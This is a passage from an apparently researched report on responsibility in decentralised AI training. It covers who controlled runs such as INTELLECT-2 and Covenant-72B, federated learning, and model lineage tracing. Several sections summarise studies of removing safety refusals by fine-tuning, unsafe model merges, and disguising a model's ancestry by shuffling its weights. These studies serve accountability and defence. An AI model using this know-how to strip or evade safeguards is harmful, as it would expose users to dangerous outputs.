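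Orion-100B reduces the cost by splitting the model among the participants, so that each needs only one processor, at about $1.25 an hour. Its organisers rented all 48 processors, stopped after two days to save money, and have not yet opened the system to strangers. By Kryś and colleagues' definition, it was a distributed run. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, propose another way to split a model, with each participant training one block separately. A contributor who holds only a fragment cannot run the finished model, so such designs make safety testing depend even more on whoever assembles the pieces.

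Prime Intellect has gone back to central training for its largest models. It trained INTELLECT-3, which has more than 100 billion parameters, on 512 processors it chose itself. FriendliAI's *INTELLECT 3.1* describes a successor that builds on that model.

### Who made the decisions

Four of these runs went far enough to show who performed each role.

| Role | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
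|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the protocol | Prime Intellect, using DiLoCo | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI and academic partners, on the Bittensor network |
| Chose the data | Prime Intellect and partners | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI and partners |
| Started the run | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
| Could halt it | Prime Intellect, which could pause and rewind it | Prime Intellect, through the central cluster | Probably Nous Research | Probably Covenant AI, which hosted the data |
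| Tested the result | Prime Intellect and partners | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI's researchers tested one version for comparison | Covenant AI and partners |
| Published the weights | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Participants' software uploaded interim versions; Nous Research planned the final release | Covenant AI |

The answers about halting are the least certain, because they are inferences from who controlled the equipment. The hardest case is Psyche, where a program on a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain jointly) moves each run from one phase to the next and pauses it if too few participants remain. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes these runs as having "no human intermediary". But the same announcement says that the company has decided to move on from Consilience, and describes what it will train next and which datasets it will mix.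 Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* told people who wanted to take part to contact the company.

Organisers also made important choices during the runs. Prime Intellect's team changed INTELLECT-1's data mix about 80% of the way through. Covenant's researchers lengthened their training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and later adjusted how strongly each round changed the model. After the decentralised stage, they fine-tuned the model into a chatbot themselves. Contributors had no part in that stage, which is when developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

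A contributor's share of the work is therefore a poor guide to their share of control. In INTELLECT-2, the outside computers did about four and a half times as much computation as the central cluster, but only the cluster could change the weights. Contributors' main power was to leave, which could have delayed a run if enough of them had left together. They had no formal say in whether Prime Intellect or Covenant AI published the result.

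Each of these runs had a central team responsible for the duties that matter most for safety (choosing data, testing and deciding on release), but that did not ensure the team performed them well. Lidin and colleagues report the chat model's scores on 13 benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. None of them measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests. INTELLECT-1's results include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but otherwise focus on ability. Decentralisation does not explain this gap, since each team had the finished model and could have run safety tests as easily as the tests it did run.

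The contributors would be poor candidates for most safety duties. They ran the organiser's software on the organiser's data, and one could replace another without changing the model much. They are also hard to identify. INTELLECT-1's acknowledgements list many of them only by online nicknames. Covenant could report only that it had "at least 70" participants, because it counted them by identity numbers that can change owners. INTELLECT-2 recorded contributions under cryptographic addresses, which let the network expel cheats and keep their work out of the model but didn't identify anyone who could be made to pay compensation.

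### Could a network have nobody in charge?

Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about a possible future network in which participants coordinate directly with one another. If one computer fails, the others reorganise and carry on, and a replacement gets the model and its instructions from them. No company runs a central server, so a government trying to stop a dangerous run would have nobody to give the order to. People could train or use models with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

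This would go further than ordinary open release. Anyone can copy open weights, but running a powerful model at scale still takes expensive chips, mostly in data centres whose owners a government can find. A network of small contributors might remove that point of control as well. Kryś and colleagues add that the decentralised AI community has recognised the lack of an off-switch but has no clear solution.

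The training runs so far have had named organisers, but future runs may not. Jaghouar and colleagues, who organised the INTELLECT-2 run, acknowledge in their report that the software that assigned work and found new participants was centralised. They regard this as a limitation and plan to replace it with a design in which participants coordinate among themselves.

A dispute over Covenant-72B shows how hard it can be to tell who is in charge. The training run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants in its own cryptocurrency. In April 2026, a month after the model came out, Covenant AI left the network. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". Three people formally approve changes to the network, but Dare alleged that Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, controlled the group. He also alleged that Steeves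 had suspended Covenant's rewards and removed its moderators' powers. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Steeves responded without addressing the allegations.

Dare was a party to the quarrel, and outsiders cannot easily check the account. But the training run had an organiser either way. Covenant AI designed the run, chose its data and published the model. If Dare is right, Steeves could also put pressure on Covenant by cutting off the money that attracted participants. An injured person would have difficulty because two parties each had some control and each could blame the other.

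Steeves predicted that Covenant's departure would produce the first "headless" projects on Bittensor. Later that month, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans for a model more than ten times the size of Covenant-72B on the part of the network Covenant had left. That run would test the idea of a headless project better than any in the table, because the people who wrote the training method had gone.

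Even in a headless run, somebody has to write or adapt the software, choose the first dataset and invite people to join. Those people can explain their choices, and others can judge them. But they might lose the ability to intervene once the run has started. Thompson's named overseer would be of little use in such a network, because an overseer has to be able to act on the faults they find. It would make more sense to hold people accountable for deciding to launch a run that nobody can stop.

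Existing law offers some ways to identify a responsible party. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the model's provider, and American courts have had to decide whether people who govern a project through their cryptocurrency holdings can be liable for it. Both approaches work better when the organisers are known.

There may be time to settle the harder cases. The computation used in decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold recently for the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that organisers can gather enough computers to do so this decade. It also warns that rules that rely on monitoring large data centres will not cover these projects. Rules that apply to organisers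 could, but only if a project has organisers.

### When contributors keep their data

Federated learning usually has a coordinator, but the coordinator cannot see the training data. It sends a model to organisations or devices that hold private data. Each trains a copy on its own data and returns the changes, which the coordinator averages. The arithmetic is much the same as in decentralised training, and Toth and Oprisa place both among methods in which full copies of a model train separately before averaging. The difference is that in federated learning the data never leave their owners.

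Kryś and colleagues point out that people hesitate to give AI developers their conversations, car data or security-camera recordings. Training on such material without collecting it could produce models that suit local needs better, and could let countries cooperate without sending data across borders.

But it also shifts the duty to filter out unsafe data from the organiser to the contributors. In the runs above, the organiser chose the text and could have filtered it. A federated coordinator can decide whom to invite and set rules about what data they may use, but only the contributors can inspect that data and remove harmful or mistaken material. They may be much worse at this than a specialist, and each sees only its own data.

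Some checks for dishonest work also become unavailable when contributors keep their data private. Gauntlet compares a participant's effect on assigned and unassigned text, so whoever runs it must have both. Psyche's plan to repeat participants' work requires a second computer with the same data. A federated coordinator can limit the size of each change and test the averaged model on its own examples, but those tests catch only the faults they cover.

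An unusual contribution also doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If a hundred hospitals train a model together, one that specialises in rare diseases will return changes unlike the others'. Discarding those changes might remove either an error or the knowledge that the model lacked. If all the hospitals are weighted equally, each accounts for only a hundredth of the average in any round, so a moderate error may not show up at all.

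Finding the source of a fault afterwards is even harder. A coordinator that kept every contribution could leave one out, recalculate the average and see whether the fault went away. But the hospitals would have trained from the faulty model in every later round, so they would have to repeat those rounds too. Many coordinators could not run this test at all, because individual contributions can reveal something about the private data behind them. Some systems therefore encrypt the contributions so that the coordinator learns only their total, and the coordinator then cannot tell which hospital made the mistake.

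Outsiders have even less information. Thiel could find abuse images in LAION-5B because LAION had published its list of links, but no researcher could search data scattered across private machines in the same way. A coordinator that wants to be able to trace faults has to arrange this before training starts, for instance by requiring contributors to keep a record of what they used and to let an auditor inspect it on their premises.

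Suppose the collective in the running example had borrowed computers from 70 strangers. This would make little difference to the injured user, because the collective would still have chosen the data, tested the model and released it. Now suppose it had instead trained the model on private notes from 100 clinics, and one clinic's notes contained wrong doses. If the health app repeated a wrong dose, the collective could explain how it had picked the clinics and what tests it had run. But without records from the clinics, it could not tell the user where the error came from, and the clinic responsible might not know either.

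## What happens to a model's safeguards when others fine-tune or merge it?

Once a model's weights are public, blame for a bad result depends partly on what each later person changed, and on what the people before them could have expected or prevented. This applies whether a collective, a pool or a company trained the model.

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model picks up most of its knowledge from an enormous body of text, including any dangerous knowledge in it. In post-training, the developers use much smaller sets of examples to turn the model into an assistant and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The model may still have the information it refuses to give, and later training can remove the refusal without removing the information.

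### Fine-tuning, harmful and harmless

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they put 330 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, and counted the share with the worst rating. Training on a tiny amount of deliberately harmful data removed most of both models' refusals. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

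Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may forget their safety training, or that training them to be helpful may work against it. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5's share of harmful responses to 19.7%, still more than three times the share before fine-tuning. Checking the training data for harmful content would not have helped, because it contained little or none. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can badly weaken a model's safety, and that tools for detecting toxic text will not flag them.

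Measurements on newer models are less alarming. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on five harmless datasets, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and recovered later. By the end, only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had become more harmful on average. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and the 4-billion-parameter model was safer.

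Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that even five nearly identical fine-tuning runs produced models with different harmfulness scores. It also warns against counting refusals alone, since a model may refuse most requests and still give abusive answers to the rest. The 2023 result is best read as a warning that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. It doesn't show whether a particular model's safeguards have weakened, so fine-tuners have to test their own versions, preferably in more than one way.

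Medical models are a more worrying case, and the closest to the health app in the running example. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two Qwen 3 models with medical fine-tunes of them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) gave models pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. A medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B made biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 for its base model, though chance could explain much of the gap.

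Such losses are avoidable. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also compared medical models with their base models and found that Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, but UltraMedical was safer. It concludes that keeping a medical model safe takes deliberate design.

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals will usually succeed. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complying with 72% to 79% of harmful requests, and a model twice the size was no more resistant. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The collective in the running example therefore had good reason to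 expect the removal of its model's safeguards, though it could not have known who would do it.

The amount of computation used to modify a model does not reliably indicate how much its safety changes. Each hobbyist removed the model's refusals using one fifteen-thousandth of the text the collective used, far below the one-third of the original computation at which the European Commission's guidelines start to treat a modifier as a provider.

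### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuners have several ways to keep a model's safeguards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as forgetting, and adapts techniques for teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones. RefusalGuard's method preserved refusals even when the new training data was harmful.

A later party can also repair a model that somebody else has damaged. *HyperSafe* (2026) restores refusals while the model is running. Its developers tested it on 12 fine-tunes of Llama 3 not used in building it, and the average share of harmful answers was at most 0.1% on each of three tests. Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens for harmful content, let through 6.5%, 6.7% and 53.6% on the same tests. The third comparison favors HyperSafe because its developers had trained it on other questions from the same collection.

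*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a patch that requires no further training, but does not claim that the patch fully restores a model's safeguards. The researchers searched about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models for those whose documentation described the task, method, data and safety. They evaluated 14 models, some of which were intentionally unsafe. They acknowledge that this selection favours well-documented models, so the anonymous uploads that most need a patch are probably underrepresented.

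All these tools depend on someone choosing to use them. The company behind the health app could have added a repair without the collective's help, but the collective could not make anyone install one.

### What merging combines

A merge author can give each fine-tuner's change any weight, not just the half that simple averaging assigns. If the base has weights $\theta_0$ and the two fine-tunes have $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, then

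$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_1(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + \lambda_2(\theta_2 - \theta_0)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the merge author's chosen weights.

Averaging the weights of several models usually works only if the models share an ancestor. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why. The units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections changes where the network stores its numbers but not how it behaves. A layer of only ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Two networks that started from different random numbers will almost certainly have different arrangements, so averaging them mixes numbers that do unrelated jobs. Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because they keep its arrangement.

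They also stay close together. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, a measure of a model's errors, and let $C$ be a limit on how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change. For a simple average, Song and Zheng give the bound

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{C}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2$$

The left side is the penalty for merging, which is how much worse the merged model is than its parents' average. Halving the distance between the parents cuts the largest possible penalty to a quarter. But the bound covers only the errors that the loss counts, so a developer who measures coding errors will learn nothing from it about refusals.

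### How safeguards fare in a merge

In a paper subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", Hammoud and colleagues (2024) studied merges in which one parent model is unsafe. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, say the study showed that a misaligned parent can compromise the safety of a merge with aligned ones.

This affects each hobbyist's defence in the running example, that the merged model would have lacked refusals anyway. Suppose the base model's tendency to refuse is 1 and each hobbyist's change lowers it by 1. Equal averaging gives $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$. With only one of the changes it gives $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so on this arithmetic the defence fails, because it took both changes to remove the refusals completely. Real models don't combine so neatly, and the defence holds if one parent model without refusals is enough to remove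 them from the merged model. Anyone who has the files can check by repeating the merge without one hobbyist's change and testing the result.

Some merging methods protect safety better than plain averaging. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) use example questions to estimate which weights matter most to each skill, in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. They then leave out changes to any weight that matters to more than one skill, so that learning to code, for example, doesn't overwrite the safety training. They merged Llama 3's chat version, which complied with 21.5% of harmful requests, with a coding version that complied with 61.25%. Adding the two versions' weight changes together in the ordinary way produced a model that complied with 38%. LED-Merging reduced this to 14.75%, which is lower than either parent model but still about one request in seven.

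The method reduces ability, at least in mathematics. A LED merge of the chat model and a maths specialist solved 49.89% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 79% for the specialist alone. Most of that loss comes from merging itself, since a merge using the ordinary method solved 54.59%.

Two models trained for safety can also interfere with each other when merged. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Google's Gemma 3, one to grade medical requests by how harmful they were and one to refuse harmful requests. The first graded 77% correctly and the second refused 88%. When they merged the two using four standard methods, every merged model still refused more than 81% of harmful requests, but none graded more than 12.9% correctly, which is worse than guessing at random among the four grades. The refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times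 as much as the grading training, and largely overrode it.

The experiment used one small model and equal weights, so other merges may turn out better. But it shows how a merge author could get a good score on a standard refusal test and miss the loss of a skill that a health app might need. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models that each pass a safety check can produce an unsafe model when merged. So a merge author cannot rely on the parent models' test results, even if those results were reported honestly.

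### Is the public base a "safety floor"?

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argue that merging a chat model with its base model, the version from before post-training, adds no new risk. Chat models tend to be overconfident, and the merges made their confidence more accurate but risked weakening their safeguards. The base model, which they say represents the "Safety Floor", is already public, so anyone who wants a model without refusals can download it. In their view, a merged model is therefore "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

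They are right about determined wrongdoers, who gain little from a merge if the base model already gives them the same knowledge. But their measurements don't fully support the rule. They tested merges on ToxiGen, where a higher score means less toxic output, and on WMDP, where a higher score means more hazardous knowledge.

| Model | Version | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | WMDP (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
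| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Before post-training | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| | Merge, 90% chat model | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| | Chat model | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Before post-training | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| | Merge, 90% chat model | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| | Chat model | 82.8 | 58.4 |

All nine Qwen merges scored below the supposed floor on ToxiGen, and several merges in each family scored above both parents on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small and may be noise, but the word "inherently" is too strong. The loss of protection is much larger. Gemma lost about two-thirds of its post-training gain on ToxiGen when it was moved a tenth of the way back, and Qwen lost all of its gain.

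The floor also fails if a later developer adds something the base model never had. Merging two versions of the same model mostly recombines their existing capabilities, but a fine-tuner can add new material, such as technical text about dangerous pathogens that the collective had deliberately excluded. The resulting model is more dangerous than anything previously available, and the fine-tuner is responsible for the difference. The more thoroughly the collective cleaned its data, the weaker the fine-tuner's claim that the danger was already public.

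Hu and colleagues found that some merges beat both parents on difficult general tests. On one test, a merge of two versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 44.25%, compared with 42.35% for the version before post-training and 39.82% for the chat version. A more able model with weaker refusals could be more useful to a wrongdoer than either parent, even if merging added no new knowledge.

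Finally, the argument is about what people could obtain if they went looking for an unsafe model, but the injured user in the running example wasn't looking for one. A company is unlikely to put a raw pretrained model into a health app, because it isn't an assistant, but it might well use a merge that behaves like a finished product. The merge could therefore harm users who would probably never have encountered the raw model, even though that model was free to download.

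### Removing the knowledge before training

If refusals are so easy to remove, a collective can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

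The filter had two stages. A program first searched the pretraining documents for terms on a blocklist and kept the 91.58% that contained fewer than two. A small language model then judged whether each of the other documents was really about the dangerous subject. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms.

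The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored close to chance on the harder of two tests of the biology. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a rival safeguard added after pretraining. The Wikipedia result may matter more in an ordinary derivation chain, where most fine-tuners aren't trying to restore such knowledge.

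A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with a question, and none of the defences tested held up when someone did this and also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. So filtering might keep a pathogen's details out of the collective's model, but it could not make the model cautious about giving health advice.

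The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. Each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle is getting good training material, and point out that the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create. They measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, on models that were weak for their size. Casper and colleagues, who include both lead researchers from Deep Ignorance, report that one attempt at filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They add that developers seldom publish enough about their filters to explain why results differ.

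*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extended data filtering to models that work with proteins instead of text, leaving viral proteins out of their training data. The models became worse at handling viral proteins but not others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper describes strict filtering as the safeguard that has proved hardest to remove so far, but calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

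Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. This advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

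Those figures are far below the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, but the two experiments used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery, so the results don't contradict each other. They show that a claim of "tamper resistance" means little unless readers know how the model was tested. Even 2.09 million tokens is about one five-hundredth of what each hobbyist in the running example used. If the collective had suppressed a subject this way and a hobbyist had trained on text about it, the protection would probably not have lasted.

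### What each link can foresee and do

Countries differ in how much legal weight they give to foreseeability, but the evidence is enough for a practical answer about what each party could have known and done.

| Link | What it can foresee | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Somebody will remove the refusals | Filter data, test the model after deliberate tampering, release it in stages | Keep refusals in other people's copies |
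| Fine-tuner | Training may weaken safeguards, even on harmless data | Add safety examples, test before and after, publish what changed | Control later merges |
| Merge author | One unsafe parent may spoil the merge, and safe parents may not combine safely | Choose documented parents, use a safety-preserving method, test the result | Reconstruct training that nobody recorded |
| Company that deploys the model | A model of unknown origin may lack safeguards | Test it for the actual use, add repairs and filters, withdraw the product | Change the versions that others publish |

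The collective's best opportunities to protect its model's safeguards come before release. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model ran on its own servers, but as Casper and colleagues observe, it could not have done the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model. They recommend giving access to a limited group first, so that developers can find problems while they still control the weights. They also urge developers to test how a model behaves after someone has tampered with it. They know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. A volunteer collective can more easily show that its model refuses dangerous requests on release day, but it would learn little from that about the versions people will go on to use.

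Developers later in the chain have less to do, and most of it takes little effort compared with training a model. Either hobbyist could have stated on the model's page that the refusals were gone. The merge author could have tested the merged model on a few hundred harmful requests. The company had the strongest reason to test, since it alone knew that the model would give health advice.

What the developers should have tested for depends on how the user was hurt. If the user asked how to do something dangerous and the app explained it, the missing refusals matter, and so does the hobbyists' role in removing them. If the user asked an ordinary question and got a wrong dose, a model with its refusals intact might have given the same answer. The hobbyists would then have a much better defence, and attention would shift to the model's medical accuracy and the company that chose it for the job.

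## Can a model's ancestry be established?

The hobbyists need a defence only if somebody can show that their models went into the app. The injured user starts with the name of a company, which may know only which account it downloaded the model from. A collective that finds a dangerous fault in its model needs to know which later models inherited the fault so that it can warn the people using them. Both the user and the collective have to rely on records the makers left or on traces of ancestry in the models themselves.

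### What the records leave out

EU law obliges some makers to document their models, but most of the records that a stranger can look up are voluntary.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The maker's own account of the model's origin, data, tests and limits | Anything the maker did not know or did not write down |
| Base-model field on Hugging Face | The parent model or models, in a form that software can read | Any check that the entry is true |
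| Version history | Changes to the files since the maker uploaded them | Training and merging that happened before the upload |
| AI bill of materials | An inventory of the model's licence, data and other components, in a standard format | Whatever the maker's other documents leave out |

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the models that named no base model were trained from scratch and don't have one. But if most open language models descend from other models, as Ritch reports, many of the rest must have a base model that isn't named.

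The count also doesn't show how often a declared parent is wrong. Records can be wrong without anyone being dishonest, for instance when a third party uploads another copy of somebody's model (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, 2026).

These gaps also affect the largest studies of model families. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traced family trees using Hugging Face's information about 1.86 million models, but because the trees are built from declarations, they leave out any undeclared link. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns of "lineage mirages", in which sparse records hide a model's true history, and adds that merging makes reconstructing that history unreliable.

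Bills of materials come from the software industry, where companies list a program's components so they can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Two standards, CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0, now also cover AI models. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used an automatic tool to produce CycloneDX bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. About 73% gave a licence, 39% named datasets and 10% contained an assessment of safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

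The tool may have caused some of these gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although model cards are supposed to include one. A more basic problem for tracing ancestry is that none of the fields in the score records a parent model, so a bill could score highly without showing where the model came from.

A bill of materials produced after a model's release can only reorganize what the maker has already written. Erfan and colleagues describe another tool, AIBoMGen, that records the data and computing environment during training and signs the result. The tool would produce better evidence, but only if a hobbyist or merge author chose to use it.

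### How many people trace a model's ancestry

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use Hugging Face models in software on GitHub. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

The most common obstacle overall was that information about a model's ancestry was scattered across GitHub, Hugging Face and research papers, which 54.0% of producers and 42.1% of consumers mentioned. Undocumented base models were a problem for 40.0% of producers and 45.3% of consumers, and were the obstacle consumers mentioned most. Some respondents also struggled to separate overlapping modifications (36.0% of producers and 24.2% of consumers) or complained that there was no standard format for recording ancestry (34.0% and 27.4%).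 Respondents mostly relied on Hugging Face's labels and model cards to verify a base model. Only 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audited a model by hand or inspected its weights.

The two groups wanted different remedies. Producers preferred standard names for models, compulsory version numbers that show the kind of change made, and a visual family tree. Consumers preferred a compulsory template for model cards and a requirement to disclose parent models and training dependencies, followed by standard names. Neither group showed much enthusiasm for formal bills of materials. Among producers, 60.0% expected people to resist compulsory use of SPDX 3.0, as did 34.7% of consumers, and no consumer picked it as a beneficial change. Ajibode and colleagues think the main difficulty is collecting reliable information about parent models, which must exist before any tool can put it in a bill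 of materials.

These figures probably overstate how carefully people trace models. Only about 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the consumers replied. The researchers could contact only the 5,981 producers, out of 90,351, who had a public email address on a linked GitHub profile. Somebody like the anonymous merge author in the running example would probably not have received the survey.

### Comparing two models' weights

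Without records, an investigator can examine the models directly. A new model's weights start as random numbers, and training changes them but leaves traces of their starting values. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights instead. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models with the same architecture had separate random starts.

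Since shuffling a layer's units leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, an investigator can compare models A and B as follows:

1. Measure how similar the weights of A and B are, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's units at random to make a copy that behaves identically, and measure how similar the copy is to B.
3. Repeat this for $T$ copies, and count the number $k$ that are at least as similar to B as the original was.

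The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated:

$$p = \frac{1+k}{T+1}$$

If the models are unrelated, the order of A's units has no connection with the order of B's, so many shuffled copies of A will match B just as well as the original. If they are related, units in the same positions still resemble each other, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. When none of 99 copies matches as well as the original, $p$ is 0.01. An investigator who accepts every result at or below that level will wrongly link about 1% of unrelated pairs.

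Zhu and colleagues also designed a faster version that can produce much smaller p-values. They ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor Llama 2. That is 750 times as much text as each hobbyist in the running example used, so ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to hide a model's base.

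Deliberate disguise is more of a problem, because someone can defeat the basic test by shuffling a model's units after fine-tuning it. A more robust version first works out which units in the two models correspond, and it still recognised a descendant after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. But this version has no mathematical guarantee about how often it will be wrong.

A similarity score also means little unless people know how similar unrelated models usually are. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of a Huawei model and those of an Alibaba Qwen model. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that people argued about the number for days until somebody compared it with the correlations for unrelated pairs, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

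Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports these background figures with every result. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading the usual 15 gigabytes. In a test on 13 models whose publishers had documented their parents, it picked the right parent every time. It also made no false links among 107 unrelated pairs, but with so few pairs, the actual rate of false links could be as high as about 3%.

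### Recovering the recipe of a merge

The same tool can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. If an investigator has the base, both fine-tunes and the merged model, the only unknowns in the merging formula are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the proportions in which the merge author combined the two changes. The investigator can then look for the two values that best fit the model's billions of weights. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their tool still labelled the result ambiguous. Two of the parents were very similar, and the merging method had added random noise.

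The investigator also has to know which models to test as possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested a model against its grandparents but left out its real parent, the calculation gave one grandparent a 44% share, which reflected common ancestry rather than how the model was made.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers. The new model may learn the old one's behaviors, including bad ones, without inheriting any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent.

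### Comparing the answers

An investigator can often still question a model that a company may refuse to hand over. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use thousands of random text fragments whose next word is hard to guess. They give each fragment to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, then compare the next token each one produces. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that the suspect is descended from that parent.

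On more than 600 models, with 3,000 fragments each, the test found 80% to 90% of the real links, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real. With more fragments, it found more descendants but also reported more false links, because it began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. Heavy fine-tuning can also change a model's answers so much that the test misses the model's parent.

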